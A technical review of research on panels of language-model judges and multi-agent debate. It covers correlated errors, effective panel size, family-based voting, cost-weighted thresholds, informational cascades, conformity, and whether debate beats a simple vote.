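Several studies have calculated the effective size of panels of judges, which are models that label or grade texts and vote without discussion. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, ρ averaged 0.39, which gave the panel an effective size of 2.2. Adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on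 51. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent votes. Other panels did little better. *SynthAVE* (2026) puts 21 judge configurations at about 2.6 effective votes on product data, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten open-weight judges at 3.5.

Part of the correlation in Kohli's panel may come from the test. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the annotators disagreed strongly on a third of the items. If the models all read an ambiguous sentence one way and a narrow majority of annotators read it another way, the models' shared reading counts as a shared error. But ambiguous labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the panel's effective size was just as low (2.0) when Kohli had the models compare pairs of responses on the RewardBench benchmark.

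A panel with a low effective size may or may not beat its best member. Kohli's panel was about as accurate as its best judge on the main dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). The panel in *SynthAVE* had about the same effective size as Kohli's but was more accurate than any of its judges.

### Mixing families and giving each family one vote

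A model family is a set of models with a common developer and design, such as the various versions of Qwen. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured correlations within and between families for 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. Turkmen and colleagues did the same for 12 text models on medical questions and 13 on general-knowledge questions, all converted to true-or-false form.

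| Study | Benchmark | Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | VQAv2 | ρ | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Bugaud | TextVQA | ρ | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Bugaud | GQA | ρ | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product data | ρ | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Turkmen and colleagues | MedMCQA | λ | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Turkmen and colleagues | MMLU | λ | about 0.8 | 0.6–0.7 |

Models from different families still make many of the same mistakes. Based on the figures from *SynthAVE*, a very large group of models would have an effective size of 1.9 if they all came from one family and 2.9 if each came from a different family. Family may also matter less than the table suggests. After controlling for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on the correlation between models' wrong approvals. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that family, prompt style and training seed don't by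 themselves explain the errors its judges shared.

A model family can still distort a vote when it supplies many of the voters. Suppose that five models from one family always give the same answer and are right 80% of the time, and that two models from other families err independently. In a plain vote the five always win, so the group is right 80% of the time. If each family has one vote and the other two models are also right 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 89.6%. If they are right only 60% of the time, it falls to 74.4%. As with adding a pair of weaker voters, giving each family one vote improves accuracy at p = 0.8 only if the other two models are right more than two thirds of the time.

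Bugaud tested a family vote on the image questions, where five of the 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family. The models in each family first voted among themselves, and then the families voted, with more weight for the more accurate ones. Switching to this from an ordinary vote, with each model weighted by its accuracy, changed the score from 86.70% to 86.57% on VQAv2, from 85.87% to 85.27% on TextVQA and from 64.02% to 64.18% on GQA. On VQAv2, the best model was right and the ordinary vote wrong on 2.5% of the questions, and the family vote recovered 26% of these. But it lost 1.5 points on another 47.7% of the questions, which the ordinary vote had handled well. The loss on TextVQA came from weak families, because the family vote gave more influence to two models that scored below 50%.

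Bugaud argues that a family vote should win when errors are more correlated within families than between them, every family is right more than half the time, and the families differ in size. A milder correction did better in the experiment. It gave models from larger families less weight, without merging each family into one vote, and gave more weight to families with a strong member. It beat the ordinary vote by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on each of the three benchmarks, and setting the weights requires questions with known answers.

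The same trade-off appears in choosing which models to consult. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues compared three ways of picking a group, combining the answers with a rule fitted to labelled examples. Taking the most accurate models filled the group with OpenAI models and gave an error of 17.0% with five members. A method that penalised similar answers gave up too much accuracy for variety. After starting with the strongest model, it added two that were right only about 66% and 67% of the time, and its error levelled off at around 17.3%. Their own method, which estimates how much new information each further model would add to the group, chose strong models from several families and reached 16.3%. This was still only a modest improvement over using one model, since the strongest model alone had an error of 16.9% in one of the runs.

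Fortuna and Bertalanič found that plain votes among different models were much more accurate than the average member but did not beat the strongest. Their most frequently selected group of five models had a correlation of 0.37. Its vote was 83.2% accurate, 22 points above the average of its members and 3.6 points below the best of them, gpt-oss-20b. Five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers were closer in ability, but their vote still fell 2.5 points short of the best one. A mixed group is therefore a sensible choice when nobody knows which model is best for the task, but an equal vote can improve on the best model only if the others are nearly as good.

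### Voting thresholds when one mistake costs more

A majority rule treats both kinds of mistake alike. If a group of agents is reviewing code, however, approving a faulty program may cost far more than rejecting a sound one, and the group might do better to require four approvals out of five. Li and Hai choose the number of approvals, k, that minimises

P(reject | good) + κP(accept | bad),

where κ is the ratio of bad to good proposals multiplied by the cost of a wrong acceptance relative to a wrong rejection. A higher κ calls for the same threshold or a stricter one.

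Correlated errors weaken the protection of a strict threshold. Suppose each of five agents approves 20% of bad proposals. If their errors are independent, all five approve only 0.03% of them. Now suppose one bad proposal in ten has a flaw that each agent misses 90% of the time, and each agent approves about 12% of the rest. The average is still 20%, but all five now approve 5.9% of bad proposals. Good proposals may have no comparable shared cause of error, so Li and Hai estimate the correlation separately for good and bad proposals. When the correlation is higher for bad proposals, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a vote with some dissent.

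One study collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, 20 of them open-weight, on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model judged every item once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7. Hidden-score correlations between open-weight models from different families averaged 0.58 for good items and 0.60 for bad ones. At a correlation of λ = 0.6, a majority vote among a very large number of agents, each 80% accurate, would still be wrong about 14% of the time. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote of three such samples was hardly better than a single sample.

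Li and Hai then set thresholds using half of the items and measured the losses on the other half, for values of κ from 0.25 to 4. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold based on how serious each mistake is, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering the seriousness of mistakes, which majority voting ignores. Accounting for correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but had a smaller effect on the loss. Both halves of the items came from the same four benchmarks, so thresholds set this way may do less well on a task for which the group has no labelled examples.

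## How agents revise their answers and how a wrong answer takes over

Once agents read one another's answers, the group's result depends on which agents change their answers and what they change them to. Two rates describe how an agent responds when most of its peers disagree with it. The learning rate is the probability that a wrong agent adopts a correct majority's answer, and the corruption rate is the probability that a correct agent adopts a wrong majority's answer.

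### Learning and corruption rates

Suppose three agents answer 100 questions and split two to one on every question. The dissenter can switch to the majority's answer, which corrects a wrong answer when the majority is right and replaces a right answer when the majority is wrong. For now, assume that agents in the majority keep their answers. The table gives the percentage of all individual answers that are right after one round.

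| Learning rate | Corruption rate | Majority right on 70 questions | Majority right on 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | No discussion | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.7% | 42.7% |
| 60% | 20% | 68.7% | 50.7% |
| 20% | 60% | 55.3% | 37.3% |

When the learning rate (L) and the corruption rate (C) are both 60%, discussion raises the accuracy of individual answers by eight points on the easier question set and lowers it by four on the harder one, although the agents behave the same way on both. If the majority is right on a share m of the questions, discussion raises this accuracy only if L/C is greater than (1 − m)/m.

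A majority vote would still be right on 70 or 40 questions in every row, because a dissenter who joins the majority only widens its margin. The rates directly affect the group's answer when it comes from one agent, such as the last speaker in the groups of Becker and colleagues. The result of a vote can change only if an agent leaves the majority. A cascade that starts from a correct majority has two steps. First, an agent gives up the right answer even though most of the group shares it, as B did in the party example. Then the remaining correct agents face a wrong majority and adopt its answer, as A and C did. The corruption rate describes only the second step.

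### Majorities and minorities in logic puzzles

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, measured how agents behave in each of these positions. Their puzzles have between four and nine characters. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents have to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Most groups had three agents, often from different models such as GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each agent first assigned all the roles on its own. The agents then discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent decided whether to change its answer about that character. Wu and colleagues could therefore record whether an agent entered each discussion in the majority or the minority, whether it was right, and what it answered afterwards.

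Agents that started in a correct majority were still right afterwards more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on, so the first step of a cascade was rare in these groups. Agents in a wrong majority seldom switched to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right role in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of its groups. The same model did better or worse depending on its teammates. These figures are not learning rates, because the agents had to move against the majority.

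A lone correct agent was more likely to keep its answer than a lone wrong agent was to correct its own. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards an agent's first position. The comparison is not quite clean, though. With three possible roles, two agents may agree on one wrong role while the third holds another, so some lone wrong agents had no correct majority to learn from.

Groups seem to have done better when they started without a majority. In a regression over 745 games that controlled for starting accuracy, group size and puzzle size, the final share of correct roles was 8.5 percentage points higher in groups with no clear majority in their first assignments than in other groups. These groups also agreed less during the discussion. Perhaps agents examine the arguments more carefully when there is no majority to follow, but the regression can't show that.

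Wu and colleagues also asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, to rate the soundness of each argument from 1 to 4. They called an agent's behaviour rational if it followed arguments rated 3 or 4, whether its own or a peer's. Agents that did so ended up right more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 55% for those that didn't, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as an exception. This suggests that good arguments move agents towards the right answer. But if DeepSeek-R1 could solve the puzzles itself, it may have rated arguments as sound because their conclusions were correct. Following sound arguments would then be nearly the same as ending up right.

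In eight-character puzzles, teammates were right less often after a highly rated argument from GPT-5-mini (80%) than after one from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini (93%). Wu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't judge the quality of what they read. But the teammates also differed, since GPT-4.1-mini's group included the strong Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5-mini was the strongest member of its own group.

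### Informational cascades

Economists have a standard model of how a wrong answer can spread among people who all reason correctly. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published it in 1992 in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Agents choose one at a time between two options. Each has a private signal that points to the right option with probability p, and each sees what its predecessors chose but not their signals. An agent picks whichever option is more likely to be right given its own signal and the earlier choices, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

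Take p = 0.7. The first agent follows its signal. The second does the same if its signal agrees with the first agent's choice. If the signal disagrees, the evidence is balanced and the second agent tosses a coin. The probabilities after two choices are:

- both right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595
- both wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195
- one of each: 0.210

If the first two agents agree, the third follows them even when its own signal favors the other answer. The first choice cancels out the third agent's signal, and the second choice then decides the answer, since it more probably came from a matching signal than from a coin toss. The third agent would have copied in any case, so its choice gives the fourth no information, and the fourth copies too. Every later agent does the same, which is called an informational cascade. If the first two agents disagree, their choices cancel out and the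 third agent is in the same position as the first.

A cascade eventually forms, and it is wrong with probability 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 0.25. The chance that none has started after ten agents is 0.21⁵, or 0.04%, so adding more agents makes almost no difference. Agents late in the line are right about 75% of the time, only five points more often than an agent that ignores everyone else. A vote over the private signals would be right 83.7% of the time with five agents and 92.2% with eleven. The group has the information it needs for a better decision, but agents stop revealing their signals once they start copying. If an undecided agent follows its own signal instead of tossing a coin, its choice reveals more to the others, and the probability of a wrong cascade falls to 0.155.

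The usual form of debate between language models differs from the classical model. The agents see every private answer in the first exchange, so equally accurate and independent agents could adopt the majority answer and do as well as a vote. They also read each other's reasons, which may expose a mistake that the answer alone would hide, and they can change their answers in later rounds. Debates in which the agents speak in turn are closer to the classical model, because an early speaker can influence everyone who follows.

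Simultaneous debate can still lose information after the first exchange. In the second run of the party example, A and C saw three answers of 8. B had taken its answer from E, so the three answers contained less independent evidence than three answers reached separately would have.

Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, gave a theoretical account of how repeated answers come to dominate. They treat a model's answer as the product of a hidden concept θ, roughly its idea of what the question is about. After reading messages z₁ to zₙ, the model gives each concept a weight proportional to

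P(θ | question) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).

Each message multiplies the weights, so the effects of similar messages compound. Suppose an agent starts out four to one in favour of the right concept, and each wrong message is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. One such message reduces the odds to two to one, two make them even, and three put the wrong concept ahead by two to one. Estornell and Liu proved that as the number of similar responses grows, the concept behind them outweighs whatever the question supports. Groups of similar models therefore tend to converge on their initial majority, and if that majority rests on a misconception from shared training data, they are likely to converge on the misconception. One remedy Estornell and Liu proposed is to remove near-duplicate responses before the agents read them.

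The formula counts every message as separate evidence, which is a mistake when copies of one model wrote the messages. An agent that allowed for their correlated errors would give the fifth identical answer very little weight. The theorem describes a simplified model of how language models respond, so how strongly a real agent reacts to each extra message has to be measured. In the simplified model, the probability of switching follows a logistic curve, which a later section compares with experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash left a wrong majority in 34.4% of cases, so real agents can resist, although the majority was only two of the three agents.

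### When correct majorities collapse

Li and colleagues followed 6,925 debates to see when correct majorities turn wrong. In each debate, three copies of one model answered a question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and then discussed it for three rounds. A correct majority collapsed into a wrong one 253 times, and 248 of these collapses came from three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B. Those three and Qwen3-8B together lost 8% of their correct majorities, though they also corrected 804 wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each had one collapse in 200 debates.

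How often a model changes its answer is a poor predictor of how often it loses a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), but Sonnet lost 2.15% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.46%. Sonnet changed correct answers to wrong ones less often.

To show why fickle agents put a majority at risk, Li and colleagues use a simple calculation. If each of three agents independently abandons the right answer with probability α, at least two of them do so with probability

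3α²(1 − α) + α³ = 3α² − 2α³.

This is an upper bound on the chance of a wrong majority after one round, because the agents that leave must also choose the same wrong option. The bound is 2.8% at α = 0.1 and 21.6% at α = 0.3.

Li and colleagues state the bound for any correct initial majority, but it holds only for a group that starts out unanimous. If the group is split two to one, the majority becomes wrong when just one correct agent switches to the dissenter's answer. The probability that at least one of the two correct agents switches is 2α − α², which is 19% at α = 0.1. Initial disagreement was a good predictor of collapse in 1,365 debates by nine models, all of which began with a correct majority. When a collapsed debate was compared with a surviving one, the collapsed debate had started with more disagreement about 88% of the time, counting ties as half.

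Real debates also violate the independence assumption, because the agents share a prompt and a question, and one plausible argument can lead several of them to the same wrong option. In Li and colleagues' statistical model of the collapses, differences between questions mattered more than differences between models. If α is 50% on one question in ten and about 5.6% on the rest, the average is still 10%, but the bound for a unanimous start, averaged over the questions, rises from 2.8% to 5.8%. Li and colleagues use the formula only as a plausibility check and don't apply it to their data.

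The formula also covers only one round, but many collapses start later. The table shows the round in which a correct majority first became wrong, for the main set of debates and for a separate set of 1,200 four-round debates.

| Debates | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, 253 collapses | 58.9% | 18.6% | 22.5% | – |
| Four rounds, 75 collapses | 53.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 18.7% |

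Most collapses begin when the agents first read one another's answers, but slightly more begin in the last round than in the one before it, and the reason is less obvious. Li and colleagues point out that a group can stay right, or divided, through round 2 and then settle on a wrong answer in round 3. The way they count collapses may also contribute. They count a collapse only if the majority is wrong at the end, which excludes groups that turn wrong in round 1 and later recover. A group that turns wrong in the last round has no chance to recover. In four-round debates, the small rise moves from round 3 to round 4, which fits this explanation. Some of the groups that collapsed late might therefore have recovered if the discussion had continued.

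### What happens to right and wrong majorities

Pitre and colleagues compared initial majorities with final answers across a wider range of tasks. Their groups had three, five or seven agents, mostly open-weight models ranging in size from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. The agents could see their peers' stated confidence. The discussion ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer. In some versions, the agents could search for evidence or had assigned roles.

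The first four columns of figures below are shares of all debates. The last two are calculated from those four and show the share of correct majorities that the debate lost and the share of wrong majorities that it corrected.

| Task | Preserved | Corrupted | Recovered | Failed recovery | Right majorities lost | Wrong majorities corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 58.3% | 12.3% | 3.3% | 26.3% | 17% | 11% |
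| MMLU (academic subjects) | 52.8% | 1.4% | 13.2% | 32.5% | 3% | 29% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 36.4% | 4.8% | 24.9% | 33.8% | 12% | 42% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 34.8% | 2.0% | 12.8% | 50.3% | 5% | 20% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 19.3% | 1.8% | 16.3% | 62.7% | 8% | 21% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 6.8% | 0.4% | 56.2% | 36.6% | 5% | 61% |
| All | 35.0% | 3.6% | 20.7% | 40.6% | 9% | 34% |

Most majorities kept their answer, whether right or wrong. Ethics was the only task on which debate turned more correct majorities wrong than wrong majorities correct. Its questions have only two possible labels and give the agents little to calculate or look up, so it may be hard for a correct minority to show that it is right.

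The MedQA row may overstate how often groups recover from a wrong majority. Only 7.2% of the initial majorities were right, yet 63% of the final answers were. Agents could answer "unknown", and half of the MedQA debates contained at least one such response. If groups that began without an answer count as wrong majorities, some of the recoveries are groups finding a first answer. This would also inflate the overall recovery rate.

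Most recoveries also began without a correct minority. Groups recovered in 20.7% of all debates, but only 5.8% of all debates were recoveries in which a minority had been right from the start. In the other recoveries, the agents must have found the answer during the discussion, with or without outside evidence, or the moderator supplied it. When at least one agent outside the majority did begin with the right answer, the group still finished wrong more often than not (13.5% of all debates).

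The balance between these outcomes shifted with group size.

| Agents | Recovered | Corrupted | Correct minority prevailed | Correct minority lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.5% | 3.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 22.1% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 17.7% |

A correct minority prevailed in about 41% of the relevant debates with three agents but only 12% with seven. The share of groups that ended up right hardly changed (55% to 57%). The larger groups also contained different models, so these figures don't isolate any extra pressure from a larger majority. The standard three-agent group consisted of two Llama models and a Mistral model. Pitre and colleagues added GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma to make five, and Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B to make seven.

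Pitre and colleagues had language models label the errors in 3,211 failed debates. One label was premature consensus, which meant that agents agreed without checking the answer independently. After premature consensus, agents ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, 1.62 times as often as in comparable debates without it. Premature consensus also followed an ignored correction in 60.4% of cases, 1.22 times the usual rate. Each error may lead to the other, but Pitre and colleagues make no causal claim.

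Early agreement can look premature simply because the answer turned out to be wrong. Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but the prompt for labelling the failures was worded as if something had gone wrong, while the prompt for the successes didn't reveal the outcome. In another set of 304 debates, they paired a correct and an incorrect debate on the same question and hid all the outcomes from the labelling model. The model found premature consensus in 134 of these debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Early agreement may help to entrench a wrong answer, but on this evidence it is about as common when the answer is right.

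### Instability, conformity and evidence

An agent may change its answer after reading its peers' responses because it found a better argument or followed the majority, or by chance, since its output is partly random.

Instability alone can produce many apparent collapses. If a model gives the right answer to a two-option question in 60% of its samples, a majority of three samples is right 64.8% of the time. If three new samples then replace the first three, with no communication between agents, a right majority becomes wrong on 22.8% of such questions and a wrong one becomes right on another 22.8%. Accuracy stays the same, but the transition table looks as if the agents had often changed one another's answers.

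In a real debate, an agent normally sees its own previous answer, which should make it more stable. Li and colleagues tested the effect of also seeing peers' answers by comparing two sets of agents that started from the same private answers. One set debated as usual, while each agent in the other received the debate prompt with only its own earlier response. Across 12 multiple-choice settings, the agents revising alone collapsed onto a wrong answer less often but tied more often. If ties count as wrong, they were 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than the debating agents. If ties are scored as a random choice between the tied answers, they ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. Reading peers' answers therefore caused some of the collapses, and much of its apparent benefit came from breaking ties.

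An agent that revises alone may find a real mistake on a second look, so revising differs from drawing a fresh sample. The experiment isolates the effect of peers, but it can't separate chance from self-correction. The same uncertainty applies to the large gains in the logic puzzles. The share of four-character puzzles that the groups solved completely rose from 17% to 69% during the debates, but Wu and colleagues had no comparison group of agents that went through the characters one by one on their own.

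With more reasoning, agents lose correct majorities less often but also correct wrong ones less often. When Li and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium, the share of correct majorities it lost fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and the share of wrong majorities it corrected fell from 16% to 12%. Both changes still occurred in all eleven combinations of reasoning model and task that they tested.

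Conformity is easiest to see when the peers offer no reasons. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, showing them seven peer answers that all gave the same wrong option. They turned off random sampling, which largely rules out instability as the reason a model changed its answer. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' in 13.3% of trials. Llama-3.2-3B did so in 40.8%, while none of the others exceeded 16.9%.

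Soffer and colleagues also varied who the seven peers were supposed to be. When the prompt placed them in the model's own group, such as the same model family or an arbitrary "Group Blue", conformity rose to 16.7%. When it placed them in a different group, conformity fell to 7.6%. A model could reasonably treat seven matching answers as evidence, but an arbitrary colour label has no bearing on whether an answer is right, so at least part of the switching was not a response to evidence.

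Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. But Soffer and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Qu, Fu and Hu in which step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to accept a correct consensus. If both the corruption rate and the learning rate fall, the overall effect depends on how often the majority is right.

It is harder to show that an agent changed its answer because of evidence. One approach is to give agents better evidence and see whether the group improves. When Pitre and colleagues let agents retrieve documents for HotpotQA and MuSiQue, failures fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, whereas increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference. But retrieval also helps agents before they read one another's answers, so the drop in failures doesn't show that they persuaded each other.

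*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) scored the discussion itself in debates on 100 MMLU-Pro questions, using GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Agents had roles such as sceptic or verifier, and another model rated the quality of their reasoning. Debates scored higher when agents justified their changes of answer well, when they responded to one another, when no single agent dominated and when agreement came gradually. Among debates that began with a wrong majority, those with high scores recovered the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores.

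We would expect this result if good arguments drive recovery, but it also follows partly from how the score is defined. A wrong majority can recover only if some agents change their answers, and changing answers raises the score. The score's measure of responsiveness also counts a switch towards whichever answer has more support among the other agents, weighted by how well the agent justifies the switch. An agent that follows the majority and then writes a convincing explanation would therefore also score well.

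## Whether discussion improves on a vote

Discussion corrects some wrong majorities but also turns some right ones wrong. A group can avoid that risk by voting on the answers its members gave before discussion, and Choi and colleagues argue that this is usually the better choice. They proved that in a simple model of debate, an agent is on average as likely to be right after reading its peers' answers as before. The proof assumes that agents give right and wrong answers the same weight, and several replies to the paper drop that assumption.

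### A model in which agents only count answers

In the model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's tally divided by the total, and the agent gives the answer with that probability. An agent with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one is right with probability 0.6. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's tally for every neighbour that gave that answer.

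Suppose this agent reads four peers, each of which is also right with probability 0.6.

| Peers that are right | Probability | New tallies | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 3, 6 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 15.4% | 4, 5 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 5, 4 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 6, 3 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 7, 2 | 0.778 |

The belief always moves, but its average doesn't. The agent can expect 2.4 right answers from four peers, so its expected new belief is (3 + 2.4)/(5 + 4) = 0.6. More generally, if an agent has belief p and a total tally of S, and its n neighbours have an average belief of p̄, its expected belief after the round is

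(Sp + np̄)/(S + n).

An agent's expected next belief is a weighted average of its own belief, p, and its neighbours' average belief, p̄, so it equals p whenever p̄ = p. Probability theorists call such a process a martingale, meaning that the expected next value, given everything so far, is the present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but doesn't grow on average, however long the gambler plays.

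The condition p̄ = p holds when identical agents all read one another's answers and also count their own. It can fail when each agent sees only some of the others, as in a ring, because their beliefs diverge. It also fails in mixed groups, where a weak agent improves by reading better peers while the better peers get worse. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if every agent reads every agent's answers and all the agents have the same total tally.

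Agents with larger tallies are harder to sway, so average accuracy can rise if they are also the more accurate agents. For example, if one agent has tallies of 16 and 4 and four others each have tallies of 3 and 2, one round of discussion lowers the first agent's expected belief from 0.8 to 0.768 and raises the others' from 0.6 to 0.62. The average rises from 0.64 to about 0.65.

### How a vote can get worse when average accuracy doesn't

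The theorem covers each agent's chance of being right, but the group's vote can still become less accurate. Suppose five identical agents start with tallies of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. A vote on their private answers is right 68.3% of the time. They then all read the same five answers and move to the same new belief in the right answer, between 0.3 and 0.8. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but a second vote is right only 66.7% of the time because the shared update has given their errors a correlation of 0.05. Further rounds increase the correlation. In the extreme case, five agents that are each right 80% of the time end up making all their mistakes together, and the vote's accuracy drops from 94.2% to 80%.

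Correlation between the agents' answers helps the vote on questions that they usually get wrong. If each of the five agents starts with a tally of 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, one round of discussion raises the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%.

Conversely, individual accuracy can rise without benefiting the group, as when dissenters join a majority that would have won anyway. If the five 60%-accurate agents all adopted the majority of their private answers, individual accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, which the vote had already reached.

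### Votes and debates on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested five-agent groups of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the accuracy of a single agent, of a vote on the agents' private answers, and of a vote after two rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses.

| Benchmark | Qwen alone | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | Llama alone | Llama vote | Llama debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
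| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 37.9% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 67.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
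| HH-RLHF (preferred response) | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 44.4% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

The vote scored higher than debate on average, mostly because of arithmetic and school mathematics. Debate's leads were small, and on the 126 formal logic questions it was ahead by two questions for Qwen and one for Llama. On HH-RLHF, which offers two options, neither model did much better than chance. Longer debates did slightly worse on average. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, the vote and a one-round debate differed by at most one percentage point.

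Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the agents' answers. Using Du and colleagues' extraction method, Qwen agents scored 75.3% on GSM8K with debate and 67.0% with voting. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to state their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some earlier reported gains from debate may therefore reflect answers that the program failed to extract.

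As evidence for the martingale, Choi and colleagues show that the agents' average accuracy stays nearly flat from round to round. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. On arithmetic, Qwen's reported accuracy starts at 54.0%, although a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%. The series therefore seems to begin after the agents have read one another's answers, which leaves out the largest change. Truncated responses may explain part of the drop from 81.4% to 54.0%. *Who Convinced Whom?* reports that under the same 512-token limit (tokens are word fragments), the newer Qwen3.5-9B ran out of space before its final answer in 28% to 50% of responses.

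A flat average over many questions also doesn't show that beliefs stay the same on each one. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and all adopt the initial majority answer. Their accuracy rises to 94.2% on the first half and falls to 5.8% on the second, but the overall average stays at 50%. An experimenter would have to repeat the debate many times on each question to distinguish a martingale from majority-following.

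### Ways to make discussion favour the truth

If debate is neutral because agents count right and wrong answers alike, giving right answers more influence should help. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case where an agent that reached the right answer could no longer change it. Average accuracy for Qwen rose to between 82% and 84%, well above the vote's 76.9%. But this rule requires the answer key, and it would help agents even without discussion, since extra attempts could correct wrong answers without putting right ones at risk. Two versions that used the majority answer instead of the key reached 74% to 76%, which is better than ordinary debate but below the vote.

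Real agents seem to respond to what their peers write as well as to how many agree. In an experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, *Who Convinced Whom?* separated each disagreeing peer's reasoning from its final answer. Showing the agent only the final answer typically multiplied the odds that it would choose the peer's answer over its own by about 1.8, while showing the reasoning without the final-answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. The separation isn't clean, because reasoning often gives away the answer. Peers also give reasons for wrong answers, so the greater influence of reasoning doesn't necessarily lead agents to the right answer.

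Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, drop the assumption that all answers carry equal weight. They build on the account by Estornell and Liu in which agents infer a hidden concept, here the right way to understand the task, from one another's messages. Their theorem states that debate beats a vote on the private answers under these conditions:

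- An agent is more likely to be right if it understands the task correctly.
- The task itself fits the correct understanding better than any other.
- No agent rules out the correct understanding in advance.
- Responses are independent once the concept is fixed.
- At least one private response fits the correct understanding better than any other.

These conditions don't seem strong enough to ensure that discussion helps. In the earlier example of how repeated messages sway an agent, three wrong messages overturned odds of four to one in favour of the right concept. Six wrong messages would still do so if the agent also read one right message, and it would do better with seven messages that fitted both concepts equally well. Yet Hu and colleagues also claim that agents become more accurate after reading a set of responses if at least one favours the correct understanding than if none does.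 For discussion to help, the right responses must together provide more evidence than the wrong ones, and whether they do is an empirical question. The independence condition is also doubtful after the first exchange, because agents have then read the same messages.

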